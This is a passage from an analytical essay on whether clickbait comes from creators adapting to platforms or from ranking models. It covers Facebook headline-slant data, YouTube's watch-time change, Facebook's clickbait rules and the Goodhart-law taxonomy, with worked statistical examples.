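The first two rows measure print slant as distance from neutral, and the last row does the same for sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is). The gap in slant shrank by about 43% for political stories, while the small change in sentiment was not significant. Newspapers therefore seem to have changed the slant of their headlines, which the announcement concerned, but not the sentiment.

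The second row of the table is evidence against Shen's conclusion that newspapers moderated their political wording. A print headline 4 points from neutral added about 1.4 points to the slant of its Facebook version before the announcement and about 2.5 points afterwards. Facebook headlines came closer to the print versions, which meant more slant for the most political stories. Shen also gives a better explanation, that editors did less rewriting of print headlines for Facebook because it no longer helped as much, which would still be a response to the ranking rule.

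A change in reader demand is an unlikely explanation, given Shen's other checks. Average views per post fell by about 27% after the announcement, but comments and shares per view did not change significantly, so the platform was showing the posts to fewer people. Shen also found no significant effect on randomly chosen dates without an announcement.

The size of the effect is still somewhat uncertain. The three-week comparison covers 3,202 posts from at most eleven newspapers, and posts from the same newspaper resemble each other. Shen's standard errors allow for this, but with so few newspapers the usual correction tends to understate the uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the period, as the gap falls by about 31% when the comparison covers four weeks on either side.

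### Less reach, almost as many posts

Shen found no change in the number of posts per day around the announcement, and the longer record is similar. The table below converts the paper's totals for its sample of news outlets and political influencers into monthly averages:

| Period | News posts per month | Views of news posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to April 2022 | 16,300 | 3.6 billion |
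| May 2022 to December 2024 | 15,200 | 0.8 billion |

Views fell by about three-quarters, but posts fell by only 7%. A newspaper that has already paid for an article can post it on Facebook at almost no extra cost, so it has little reason to stop even when few people see it. The German newspapers' 30% increase in posts may have cost just as little, if they were sharing articles already written for print.

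A count of posts can therefore fail to show that creators responded, or suggest that they don't care about reach when they do. Headline wording is more informative because editors choose it separately for each outlet, and they will make the effort to rewrite a headline only if they expect something in return. Clickbait involves a similar choice, since a publisher can post the same article under a plain headline or a teasing one.

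### Estimating the platform's share of slant

The July 2022 comparison shows that newspapers responded, but not how much of their online slant came from the platform and how much from readers. Shen estimates this with a model of readers, the platform and news outlets. In the model, a reader's liking for a post depends on two distances. Leaving out some terms that don't involve slant, it is

W = u + α(s − λ)² − β(s − µ)²

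Here u is the value of the post itself, s is its slant, λ is the outlet's usual slant and µ is the reader's political position. A positive β means readers prefer posts close to their own views. A positive α means they also like surprises, such as a conservative headline from the *New York Times*.

The platform's score for the same post has its own weights on the two distances, a and b, and a further weight, ζ, on predicted engagement:

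V = v + a(s − λ)² − b(s − µ)² + ζ log(1 + eᵂ)

where v is any extra value the post has for the platform. Shen estimates the readers' weights from how often people who saw a post commented on it or shared it, and the platform's weights from how many people saw it. Before the 2022 change, the estimates were:

| Preference | Readers' weight | Platform's direct weight |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising slant | 0.229 | 0.190 |
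| Slant close to the reader's own views | 0.329 | 0.244 |

The estimate of ζ was 2.23. Shen reasons that the platform counts readers' preferences nearly three times, about twice through engagement and almost once more through its direct weights. After mid-2022, the estimate dropped sharply and became negative, which fits Facebook's statement that it was placing less emphasis on comments and shares for political content.

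The formula does not give a figure of three at realistic levels of engagement. The term log(1 + eᵂ) rises one for one with W only when nearly everyone who sees a post engages with it. Otherwise it rises more slowly, in proportion to the chance that a viewer engages. In Shen's data for the years before the change, comments and shares on news posts came to about 0.5% of views. At that rate, the engagement term adds about 0.01 times the readers' weights, instead of 2.23 times. Adding the direct weights brings the platform's total weight on slant to about 0.75 to 0.85 times the readers' own.

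Shen's other main result comes from simulating what outlets would do under different ranking rules. For each article, an editor in the model can shift the print headline to the left or right, or leave it alone. Editors weigh the downside of a change against the views and engagement they expect. Each outlet is too small to affect the whole market, so it does not have to predict what every rival will post. Shen estimates from the newspapers' actual choices that they all valued views but not comments and shares.

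In the simulation, setting the platform's direct weights on slant to zero removed about 90% of the added slant. Removing only the weight on engagement cut it by about 16%, and removing both eliminated it. The two effects overlap, so they add up to more than 100%, and here too each cause's share depends on which is counted first.

The percentages, including the 90%, also describe only the slant that the model can remove, which is less than the whole difference between online and print headlines. Shen measures them against a case in which neither readers nor the platform care about slant. Some slant remains even then, because editors in the model make partly random choices.

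Much of this result depends on how the model represents readers. It assumes that outlets want only views and that the platform alone decides who sees a post, so readers' tastes can influence outlets only if the platform acts on them. Once slant has no effect on the platform's score, outlets gain nothing by adding it, so the 100% reduction follows almost directly from these assumptions.

On the real Facebook, readers also affect a post's views by sharing it with their friends, and the model may count some of that reach as the platform's preference for slant. Comments and shares are also an incomplete measure of what readers like, since many people click and read without doing either. If the platform was using clicks or reading time to predict what these people wanted, the model would again attribute their demand to the platform. Both problems would make the 90% figure too high.

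The print headline is also a doubtful baseline, because online headlines have to suit search results and the newspaper's own website. Large newspapers employ editors for search, and the *New York Times* may have used "Affordable Care Act" online because people search for those words. The July 2022 comparison is less vulnerable to this problem, because search is unlikely to have changed on the same day.

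A headline's slant doesn't show whether it is clickbait, since a headline can use a partisan phrase and still tell readers exactly what the article contains. The study therefore supports the claim that large newspapers adjust headlines to a platform's rule, but it gives no estimate of how much clickbait they wrote because of it. Researchers could use the same pairs of headlines to test whether the online versions withheld or exaggerated more than the print versions, and whether the difference shrank when Facebook demoted clickbait.

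### Two decades of headlines

Creators may also adapt slowly, over many changes to many platforms. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. About 9 million came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and the Australian broadcaster ABC. Most of the rest came from a collection that begins in 2010 and covers news websites in 20 countries.

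Headlines grew by about five words over twenty years. They became more likely to contain a verb, a pronoun or a word such as "why" or "what", and more likely to be negative. Positive headlines became rarer, as did headlines consisting only of a noun phrase, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers". Noun phrases made up roughly half of all *New York Times* headlines in 2000.

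Nickl and colleagues also measured the same features in Upworthy's headlines and in the titles of about 2.3 million scientific preprints. On many features, news headlines became less like the preprint titles and more like Upworthy's headlines. Length alone doesn't explain this pattern. Longer headlines have more room for pronouns and words like "why", but preprint titles can be long and contain neither.

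The trends were similar in outlets of high and lower journalistic quality and across the political spectrum, though negative headlines increased more in right-leaning outlets. Different sections of the *New York Times* also changed in the same direction, so a shift in topics is unlikely to explain the trends. One would expect such a broad change if most publishers were adapting to the same competition for clicks.

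Several other causes could also explain it. Websites have more room for headlines than printed pages, written language in general may have become more conversational, and journalists copy each other. Nickl and colleagues say they lack the measurements to confirm any mechanism. Their regressions relate each feature only to the year of publication, so they cannot separate the effects of different things that changed over time.

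Writers can adopt a feature that doesn't increase clicks. Blendle's editors doubled the average length of the newspaper headlines they rewrote, but Nickl and colleagues point out that length had no effect on the click rate. The growing length of headlines is the most robust trend in their data, but it may be poor evidence that writers were adapting to clicks.

If publishers were following Facebook's rule in particular, clickbait features should have become less common, or at least grown more slowly, after Facebook began demoting clickbait in 2014. The effect should have been strongest in outlets that relied on Facebook for readers. A single linear trend fitted to two decades of data can't show whether the trend changed in 2014.

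The larger collection also finds its articles through Google News, so a change in what Google News selects could look like a change in what publishers wrote. Full-sentence headlines, for example, became more common in this collection until 2018 and then less common, but the decline disappeared when Nickl and colleagues kept only the consistently sampled outlets. The *New York Times* and *Guardian* headlines come from the newspapers' own archives, so they are better evidence of what creators did.

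A simulation can isolate the cause, which these records do not establish. *CHASE* (2026) simulated creators who repeatedly adapted their documents to a ranker based on a large language model. The ranker stayed the same throughout, and control experiments separated the effect of pursuing a higher rank from the effect of rewriting in general. Within 20 rounds, both the documents' features and the relationship between ranking success and quality had changed.

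The ranking rule never changed, so the changes in the content pool must have come from the creators' adaptation. This confirms that adaptation to a fixed rule can reshape the pool, as theoretical models of creators predict. It does not show how far real publishers adapted. The simulated creators tried only to rank higher, whereas a newspaper could also lose subscribers and its reputation, so it may stop adapting sooner.

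## Which mechanism dominated on which platform

The relative influence of creators and ranking models varied by platform. It depended largely on what the platform was ranking for, how long it kept that target, how much of the content a learned model selected, and whether creators were already making that content before the model began to favour it. Most of the evidence comes from company announcements, interviews and press reports, and many of the people quoted had a stake in the answer.

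### Content farms and Google's Panda update

Content farms, which produced cheap articles in bulk for search engines, are the clearest case of creators adapting first. Demand Media, which started in 2006, chose its topics by their advertising value. According to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011), its writers produced 2 million articles in one year, and the company had $253 million in revenue in 2010.

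Google's ranking relied little on machine learning in those years. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) reports that the company combined about 200 signals in a formula that engineers had tuned by hand. Google kept this formula even though its best learned model matched and sometimes beat it on the company's own quality measures. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reports that Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search team, remained hesitant to use machine learning more widely even after he approved a learned component called RankBrain. A learned preference for thin articles is therefore unlikely to have caused the content farms.

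Google also contributed by enlarging its index, which was part of the reason the content in it got worse. In an interview quoted in McGee's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*, Singhal said that the index had grown very quickly once Google began crawling the web faster, and that this brought in shallow articles along with good ones.

Google launched its Panda update in the United States on 24 February 2011, about five years after Demand Media started. In *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), Google compared the results with data from a browser extension that let people block sites. Panda had demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains, although engineers had not used the blocking data to build it. This is good evidence that the update demoted sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how many useful sites it also demoted.

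In April 2011 Google extended the change to all English-language users and began using the blocking data in some ranking decisions. After that, agreement between the rankings and the blocking data was no longer independent evidence that the rankings were good.

### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

At YouTube, by contrast, engineers deliberately set a learned model to maximise clicks. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, described the results in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views surged, but people often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it, and the system would count that click as a success.

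On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its ranking, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Creators could not have remade YouTube's videos overnight, so the content was nearly the same before and after the change, and almost all of the fall must have come from the new ranking. However, the 20% figure measures views, not clickbait. Some of the lost views were probably of short videos that weren't clickbait, and people who finish the videos they start click on fewer videos in the same amount of time.

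Business Insider also reports that average watch time rose from one minute to four in the year to May 2012. If views had fallen by only a fifth, a fourfold rise in time per view would have more than tripled total viewing, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

Creators made the misleading videos, and some earned a living from them. One man phoned Goodrow to complain that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. But Goodrow blames his own team's model, which makes his account more credible than most. When YouTube explained the change to creators in 2012, it also admitted that its search and suggestion features had been designed to drive views and had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails".

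The learned model had optimized for views for only about a year by then, but creators had time to respond because changing a thumbnail takes minutes. Without a count of misleading thumbnails before and after 2011, nobody can tell how much of the surge came from new clickbait and how much came from existing clickbait that the model ranked higher.

Within months of the watch-time rule, some creators made their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood, because it was trying to lengthen the whole viewing session. The creators had adapted to what they believed the rule was, so responding quickly did not necessarily bring them more views.

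YouTube's engineers later explained the choice of target in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). They wrote that ranking by click-through rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish (quoted in a 2016 blog post of the same name). They also acknowledged that they rarely observe viewers' satisfaction directly and have to infer it from noisy signals.

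*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman said that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it judged partly by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. These signals can also mislead. Becca Lewis, a Stanford University researcher, found more than 30 likes for every dislike on recent videos from a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Viewers also disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 in large numbers to protest against its policies. By 2019 the company was tracking "quality watch time" but had not settled on what quality meant.

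### Upworthy and Facebook

Upworthy's editors developed its headline style by testing headlines on the company's own site. A headline that drew clicks there was likely to draw them in Facebook's feed too, where clicks brought more exposure.

According to Nickl and colleagues, Upworthy's posts flooded Facebook feeds in 2013. Facebook then began to favour signals such as likes, shares, comments and reading time over click-through rate, and Upworthy's posts became less visible and its business faltered. Nickl and colleagues take this history from Munger, so their account does not independently confirm his.

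Upworthy's rise needed both causes. Its editors wrote the headlines, but Munger's point about earlier blogs suggests that those headlines would have reached few people without Facebook. Its fall is harder to explain. Poynter reports that a change to the feed in 2013 was bad news for publishers of "you won't believe what happens next" headlines. But Robertson and colleagues found that the odds of a click also declined in Upworthy's trials, where Facebook did not choose the headline. If readers were tiring of the style, Upworthy would have lost some traffic even under the old ranking rule.

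### Facebook's changing target

Facebook changed its ranking at least ten times between late 2013 and early 2018 in ways that affected clickbait or publishers' reach. Several of the entries below come from *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait* (Ingram, 2016). *What Does Facebook's Latest Algorithm Change Mean for Publishers?* (Ingram, 2016) describes the April 2016 change. The June 2017 entry comes from Fortune's *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017).

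| Date | Change to the ranking |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | More weight on high-quality articles |
| August 2014 | Lower rank for links that people leave quickly, or that get many clicks but few likes and comments |
| 2015 | Time spent reading in the feed counts, even without a like |
| April 2016 | Predicted reading time after a click counts, up to a limit |
| Mid-2016 | More weight on posts from friends and family |
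| August 2016 | Lower rank for Pages and websites that consistently post clickbait |
| May 2017 | Lower rank for individual clickbait posts |
| June 2017 | Less reach for people who very often post links to clickbait |
| December 2017 | Lower rank for engagement bait |
| January 2018 | More weight on comments and other interactions between people |

On average, Facebook made one of these changes about every five months. Publishers had trouble keeping up. Ingram reports that some saw their traffic from Facebook fall by as much as 40% over about six months without learning why. When Facebook began to predict reading time, some publishers thought it was rewarding long articles, although the company had capped the time it would count to avoid doing so.

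Facebook's own data supported an important part of the ranking-model explanation. In a 2016 interview published by the NZ Herald, Adam Mosseri, the executive in charge of the feed, said that people click more on headlines that withhold information but spend less time reading the articles. A model trained only on clicks would therefore have moved such headlines up even if publishers had never thought about Facebook. Some people also liked a story before clicking on it, felt deceived and came back to remove the like, so early likes could have raised a story's ranking too.

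Two years after the 2014 demotion, Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote that it had helped but that Pages still relied on clickbait. Publishers may have learned to keep readers on the page just long enough to avoid the penalty. Or the penalty may have been too small to outweigh the extra clicks, so publishers had no reason to change. Their announcement contains no figures that would settle this.

The August 2016 rule worked mainly on publishers' incentives. Facebook looked for phrases common in clickbait headlines, much as a spam filter does, and ranked all links lower if they came from Pages or websites that consistently used those phrases. A Page could escape the penalty by stopping. According to Fox News' *Facebook moves to crack down on 'clickbait' in news feeds* (2016), a *Wall Street Journal* report, publishers who relied heavily on clickbait would appear in fewer feeds and lower down. The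 rule covered links to text articles but not videos, so a publisher could keep using clickbait by switching to video.

*New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) announced that Facebook would also judge posts individually, which could lower a misleading headline in the feed even if its publisher never reacted. Facebook was now acting as if creators' adaptation and the ranking model were each partly responsible for clickbait.

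Facebook introduced the filter at different times in different languages. It added eight languages in July 2018, including Hindi, Turkish and Dutch, and then Indonesian and Bengali in December. Researchers could use these dates to measure how creators responded. If Hindi publishers wrote fewer teasing headlines after July while Bengali publishers did not change until December, the filter would be the likely reason.

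### The 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change

Facebook presented its January 2018 change as a way to encourage "meaningful social interactions". The *Wall Street Journal* used internal documents to describe the consequences in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). Facebook measured success with a points system in which its staff assigned 1 point to a like, 5 to an emoji reaction and 30 to a significant comment.

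Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% because of the ranking change. This is unusually direct evidence of adaptation, because the people who wrote the posts gave the ranking rule as their reason. But the figures are the party's own estimate, and blaming Facebook made its negative campaigning look less like a choice.

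Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make more bad content. By his account, both mechanisms were at work. The ranking first favoured divisive posts that BuzzFeed had already published, which then gave its staff a reason to write more. His complaint was about comments and anger, though, so it is only indirect evidence about clickbait.

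### Short-video feeds

In a short-video feed the model selects nearly everything, because the next video starts without the viewer choosing it. Clickbait there is an opening that promises something the video delays or never delivers. The *New York Times* published an internal TikTok formula in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021). It is a weighted sum like Facebook's, and its terms are the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected viewing time. Outsiders do not know how often TikTok changes the weights.

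A teasing opening keeps its advantage when a model ranks videos by expected viewing time. Suppose a plain 30-second video gives its answer early, and viewers leave after 12 seconds on average. In a teasing version, half the viewers leave after 5 seconds and the rest wait until the end for an answer that never comes. The average rises to 17.5 seconds, so the model ranks the teasing version higher.

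Offline tests by Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that the ranking model itself contributed to clickbait on TikTok, since correcting for titles and covers improved the ranking of a fixed set of videos. The model can also choose from far more videos than a feed of followed accounts can. But creators get quick feedback from the staged trials that Zou and Xu describe, and can adjust the opening of their next video within a day.

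### Mass-produced AI content in 2025 and 2026

AI generators have mainly changed the supply of content. Demand Media had to pay a writer for every article, while someone with a video generator can make a hundred versions of an idea at little extra cost. If each version independently has a 1% chance of passing a platform's early trials, uploading 100 versions instead of three raises the chance that at least one will pass from about 3% to about 63%.

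In this example, the ranking model determines which video succeeds, and the creator makes more like it. The creator is still adapting to the metric, but learns what succeeds mostly from the model's selection.

Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, estimated in its *AI Slop Report* (2025) that about a fifth of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed to a new account were AI-generated. One account is a small sample, and like the earlier YouTube study by Zannettou and colleagues, the estimate doesn't show that the ranking favoured these videos. Many AI-generated videos also aren't clickbait.

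In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos can't earn a share of its advertising revenue. This reduces the incentive to make them but doesn't directly change how the model ranks them. If such videos became rarer in the pool of available videos afterwards, that would support the creator explanation, although creators paid by sponsors could keep making them.

### Who gains from each explanation

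Platforms have an interest in blaming publishers, because they can then respond with a better filter instead of changing their business. Matt Cutts said in WNYC Studios' *Matt Cutts, Head of Google's Web Spam Team* that people are always trying to game the system. Babu and colleagues wrote that clickbait headlines "intentionally" leave out details. Both statements omit what the ranking rewarded, though neither is false.

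Publishers have the opposite interest, since they are not at fault if the ranking left them no choice. Ingram called clickbait a "monster" that Facebook had helped to create, and compared publishers to tenants with a powerful landlord, but he conceded that media companies inevitably try to game the ranking. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, went further in 2017 and described both clickbait and fake news as natural results of people gaming Facebook's algorithms.

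Intermediaries can also deny responsibility. According to eWeek's *Facebook Cracks Down on Clickbait Headlines in News Feeds* (2016), the *Guardian*'s site carried a link headlined "The Chilling Thing I Found Out About My Retirement Plans" the day after Facebook's August 2016 announcement. The link came from Outbrain, a service that places links to other sites' articles. Its head of marketing said the company discouraged clickbait.

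Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Goodrow blamed his own model, Singhal said that Google's faster crawling had let in shallow articles, and El-Arini and Tang acknowledged that clicks had moved clickbait up Facebook's feed. These admissions all come from platforms, which may be partly because platform engineers often explain ranking changes in public, while publishers rarely have to explain their headlines.

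### Verdicts by platform

| Case | Most likely main cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content farms, 2006–2011 | Creators, helped by Google's larger index | Fairly high |
| YouTube, 2011 to March 2012 | A learned model that maximised clicks | Moderate |
| Facebook and Upworthy, up to 2014 | Creators and ranking together, in unknown shares | High that both were necessary |
| Facebook, 2014–2017 | Creators who kept using clickbait despite the demotions | Low to moderate |
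| Facebook after January 2018 (outrage more than clickbait) | Creators adapting to weights chosen by staff | Moderate |
| Short-video feeds | The ranking model | Low |
| Mass-produced AI content, 2025–2026 | Creators with very cheap supply | Low to moderate |

The ranking model's role grew as platforms replaced hand-tuned formulas with learned models and moved from showing posts by followed accounts to recommending posts by others. A publisher in 2013 could still reach the people who followed its Page, while a new account on a short-video feed reaches almost no one unless the model recommends its videos.

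The ranking model gained influence over who gets seen, but it is less clear that it also favoured clickbait more. Platforms replaced clicks with watch time and surveys, and added filters, so a more powerful model may have been less likely to promote misleading headlines. Creators also became faster at testing what works. The evidence doesn't show that the model became a larger cause of clickbait relative to creators.

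## Whether the two mechanisms are different kinds of Goodhart failure

Each explanation of clickbait matches one kind of Goodhart failure in the simplest formal models, but not in several cases that matter for clickbait. When a ranking model picks items by clicks, the failure seems regressional, because the model also picks items whose clicks overstate their worth. When creators write for clicks, the failure seems adversarial, because they have goals of their own. If the match always held, a platform could use the kind of failure to identify who caused it and which remedy to try.

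### The models behind the names

Manheim and Garrabrant give each kind of failure a small formal model. The regressional one is

M = G + noise

where M is the metric, G is the goal and the noise follows a bell curve. Anyone who selects items with a high metric therefore selects for high noise as well as for a high goal.

The adversarial kind has several models. One is Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that people corrupt the indicators that others use to make decisions. Applied to a feed, it has a metric for each side:

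platform's metric = platform's goal + X

publisher's metric = publisher's goal × X

X is anything apart from quality that raises clicks, such as teasing wording. The publisher chooses first, knowing how the platform will rank. It keeps the items that combine a high X with something it wants, such as advertising income per visitor. If X averages zero over all possible items, the publisher's metric is uncorrelated with its goal. Among the items that the platform then selects, X is high and the correlation is positive, so the platform's selection serves the publisher.

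Manheim and Garrabrant's other adversarial models are cobra effects, in which the platform's incentive creates the gaming:

creator's new goal = creator's old goal + platform's metric

In a normal cobra effect, the creator finds and changes a cause of the metric that the platform had ignored, such as the wording of the headline. In a non-causal cobra effect, the creator only selects harder on the metric, for example by publishing whichever drafts test best. The creator had no reason to do either before clicks brought reach, so the ranking rule is one of the causes even in these models.

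### A worked example

Suppose that goal and noise are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The metric, their sum, then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Items in the top 1% by metric average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which is a metric of 3.77. Goal and noise each contribute half of that on average because they have the same variance, so the selected items have a mean goal of 1.88. If the platform could select the top 1% by the goal itself, their mean goal would be 2.67.

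Suppose a random 10% of producers add 3 to their metric without changing their goal, and the cutoff stays at 3.29. Their items then need only 0.29 before the boost, and 41.9% of those items reach it.

| | Share of pool | Share that passes | Share of selected items | Mean goal if selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed items | 10% | 41.9% | 82.3% | 0.66 |
| Other items | 90% | 1% | 17.7% | 1.88 |

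The mean goal of all selected items is about 0.88 (0.823 × 0.66 + 0.177 × 1.88), less than half its earlier value.

Part of the fall comes from keeping the old cutoff, which now lets in 5.1% of items. A feed has a limited number of places, so a platform would have to raise the cutoff, and at 4.84 only 1% of items pass, as before. Gamed items then take 97% of the places, but the mean goal recovers to 1.29 because even a gamed item now needs some quality or luck to get in. The rest of the fall comes from some producers gaming more than others. If every producer added 3, the order of the items would not change and the mean goal would return to 1.88.

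The example already blurs the distinction between the two kinds. Because the gaming producers are a random tenth, their boost is one more error that is independent of the goal. An analyst with only the records would see a metric equal to goal plus error, as in the regressional model, with an error of variance 1.81 that doesn't follow a bell curve. Bell-curve error with the same variance would give a mean goal of 1.59 in the top 1%. Gaming lowers it to 1.29 because the boost only raises the metric and goes to a few items, which then take up many of the places in the top 1%.

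### Why the tails of the error matter

The tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare, can matter more than the size of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* for an error that is independent of the goal.

To see why, suppose half of all articles are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a goal value of 0. To pass a cutoff of 3, a good article needs an error of at least 2 and a bad one needs an error of at least 3. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance 1, errors above 2 are 17 times as common as errors above 3, so nearly everything that passes is good. If the errors instead follow a power law, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1, errors above 2 are only 3.4 times as common as errors above 3.

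| Cutoff | Good articles among those that pass, bell-curve noise | Good articles among those that pass, power-law noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 77% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 63% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 57% |

With power-law noise, stricter selection makes the selected articles worse, until eventually they are no better than articles picked at random. At a high cutoff, an article gets through only if its error is huge, and its quality hardly matters.

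El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. Their theorems show how the outcome depends on the distributions of the goal and the error. When both follow bell curves, the correlation between metric and goal among the selected items shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. In the worked example without gaming, it falls from 0.71 in the whole pool to 0.30 in the top 1%, while the mean goal keeps rising. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the mean goal levels off, which is the weak law. If the error follows a power law instead, the mean goal rises and then falls, which is the strong law. When both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail.

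For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm, where ρ is the metric's correlation with the goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% may do harm. A feed that shows 20 items out of 1,000 would need a correlation of 0.9998. The rule is far too strict for bell-curve noise, as the worked example shows, so a platform would have to know what kind of error its metric has before applying it.

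These results don't involve any action by creators. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* presents its version as regressional Goodhart. If goal and error follow bell curves, a very high metric most likely reflects a moderate amount of both. If they have heavy tails, it reflects almost entirely one or the other, and if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, selection in the limit yields none of the goal. The post warns that a bell-curve model can therefore mislead, because it implies that the goal always rises with the metric, an implication also shown in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

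It is unclear how heavy the tails are for clicks. A predicted click rate can't exceed 100%, so its error can't follow a power law indefinitely. Total clicks and shares have no such limit, and a few posts get thousands of times as many as most others. A list of the day's most-clicked links may therefore be more exposed to heavy tails than a feed that ranks by predicted click rates.

### Errors that depend on the goal

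All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which a commenter on the forum post finds implausible. People usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and it may be unrelated to the goal elsewhere. For instance, smiling faces are a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. With clickbait, the error probably depends on the goal too, because a publisher with a weak article has more reason to exaggerate.

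Dependence matters because an independent error can make selection useless but can't, on average, make it worse than picking at random. If a click-ranked feed is worse for readers than a random one, the error in its clicks must be related to how good the articles are.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. It adds a benign outcome, in which the correlation between metric and goal disappears among the top items but the goal still rises to its maximum, and uses "strong" only for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum.

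When goal and error both follow bell curves, the outcome is benign whether or not the two are related, provided that the goal varies more than the error. For a high cutoff m, the mean goal of the items that pass is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if worse articles have larger errors. By this formula, a negative c raises the mean goal, so exaggerated headlines on weak articles would seem to help. But that is true only for a fixed cutoff. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.4, the top 1% of items have a mean goal of 1.91, compared with 2.18 when c is zero. For a feed with a fixed number of places, the dependence does harm.

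In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. As the cutoff rises, the mean goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that, at a given cutoff, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the usual finding that heavier tails are worse. This result too depends on comparing equal cutoffs. By their formulas, the mean goal in the limit is about equal to the fraction of items selected, however heavy the tail is, so a platform that selects a fixed fraction would do equally badly with either tail.

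### Where the pairing breaks

Clickbait can also involve causal Goodhart, because a title causes clicks without causing satisfaction. When a ranking model picks an item because of its title, it is only selecting, and Manheim and Garrabrant would call the failure regressional or extremal. In their scheme, the failure is causal when an editor rewrites the title to get more clicks, because the editor is intervening on the metric.

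This distinction between selecting and intervening does not match the one between ranking models and creators. Platforms also intervene, as Google did when it put words in bold in its search results, and creators also select, as Upworthy's editors could after testing several headlines for one story. Suppose that editors test 25 headlines whose click rates follow a bell curve. The best will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean, but the article stays the same. Picking that headline adds error to the metric without advancing the goal, apart from any benefit of a clearer headline. The editors would make the regressional problem worse even if they sincerely wanted people to read the story.

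A ranking model can produce an extremal failure without any help from creators. Manheim and Garrabrant model a change of regime like this:

G = M + x if M is at most a

G = M + y if M is above a

If y is much lower than x, the metric is a good guide up to the point a and a poor one beyond it. Sorting a large pool can take a feed past that point. In the earlier bell-curve example, clickbait made up more of the top 20 as the pool grew, so an engineer who had checked clicks against satisfaction in a small pool would have underestimated the problem in a large one.

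Feedback from users can also make a metric fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. They sampled 100,000 versions of a simple recommender and scored each one twice, once with the true amount of drift (the goal) and once with an underestimate (the metric). The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest metric score, 61,099, had a goal score of only 986, while another version had a goal score of 56,539. However, much of this gap comes from the scoring formula. A perfectly matched recommendation earns 100,000 points and one that misses by 0.01 earns about 9,000, so small differences between versions produce large differences in score. The simulation shows that the version with the best metric score can do very badly on the goal even when the two scores correlate well, but it doesn't show that real recommenders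 are this fragile.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that the four kinds of failure tend to appear as optimisation gets stronger, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. The history of clickbait doesn't fit this order well. Content farms adapted to Google when its ranking was still a hand-tuned formula, because people can game a crude metric as soon as they know it pays.

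### Is "adversarial" a separate kind?

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the other categories are defined statistically. Mixing the two types of definition makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. Its author later accepts the mixture as probably the best option available and agrees that the adversarial category is worth having, but would still split it up. One suggestion is to separate rewards whose highest point is in the wrong place from rewards that give bad incentives along the way, such as a tax whose rate jumps at a certain income. Another possible category is agents who corrupt the information that reaches the person in charge.

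The post also denies that regressional Goodhart is a case of Goodhart's law. It argues that height remains a useful measure when a basketball team selects for it, because a seven-foot player is on average better than a shorter one, even if the tallest player is not the best. This is right about the worked example without gaming, where each extra point on the metric still brings half a point of the goal, however high the cutoff, but wrong about heavy-tailed errors, where selection on the metric can stop working altogether.

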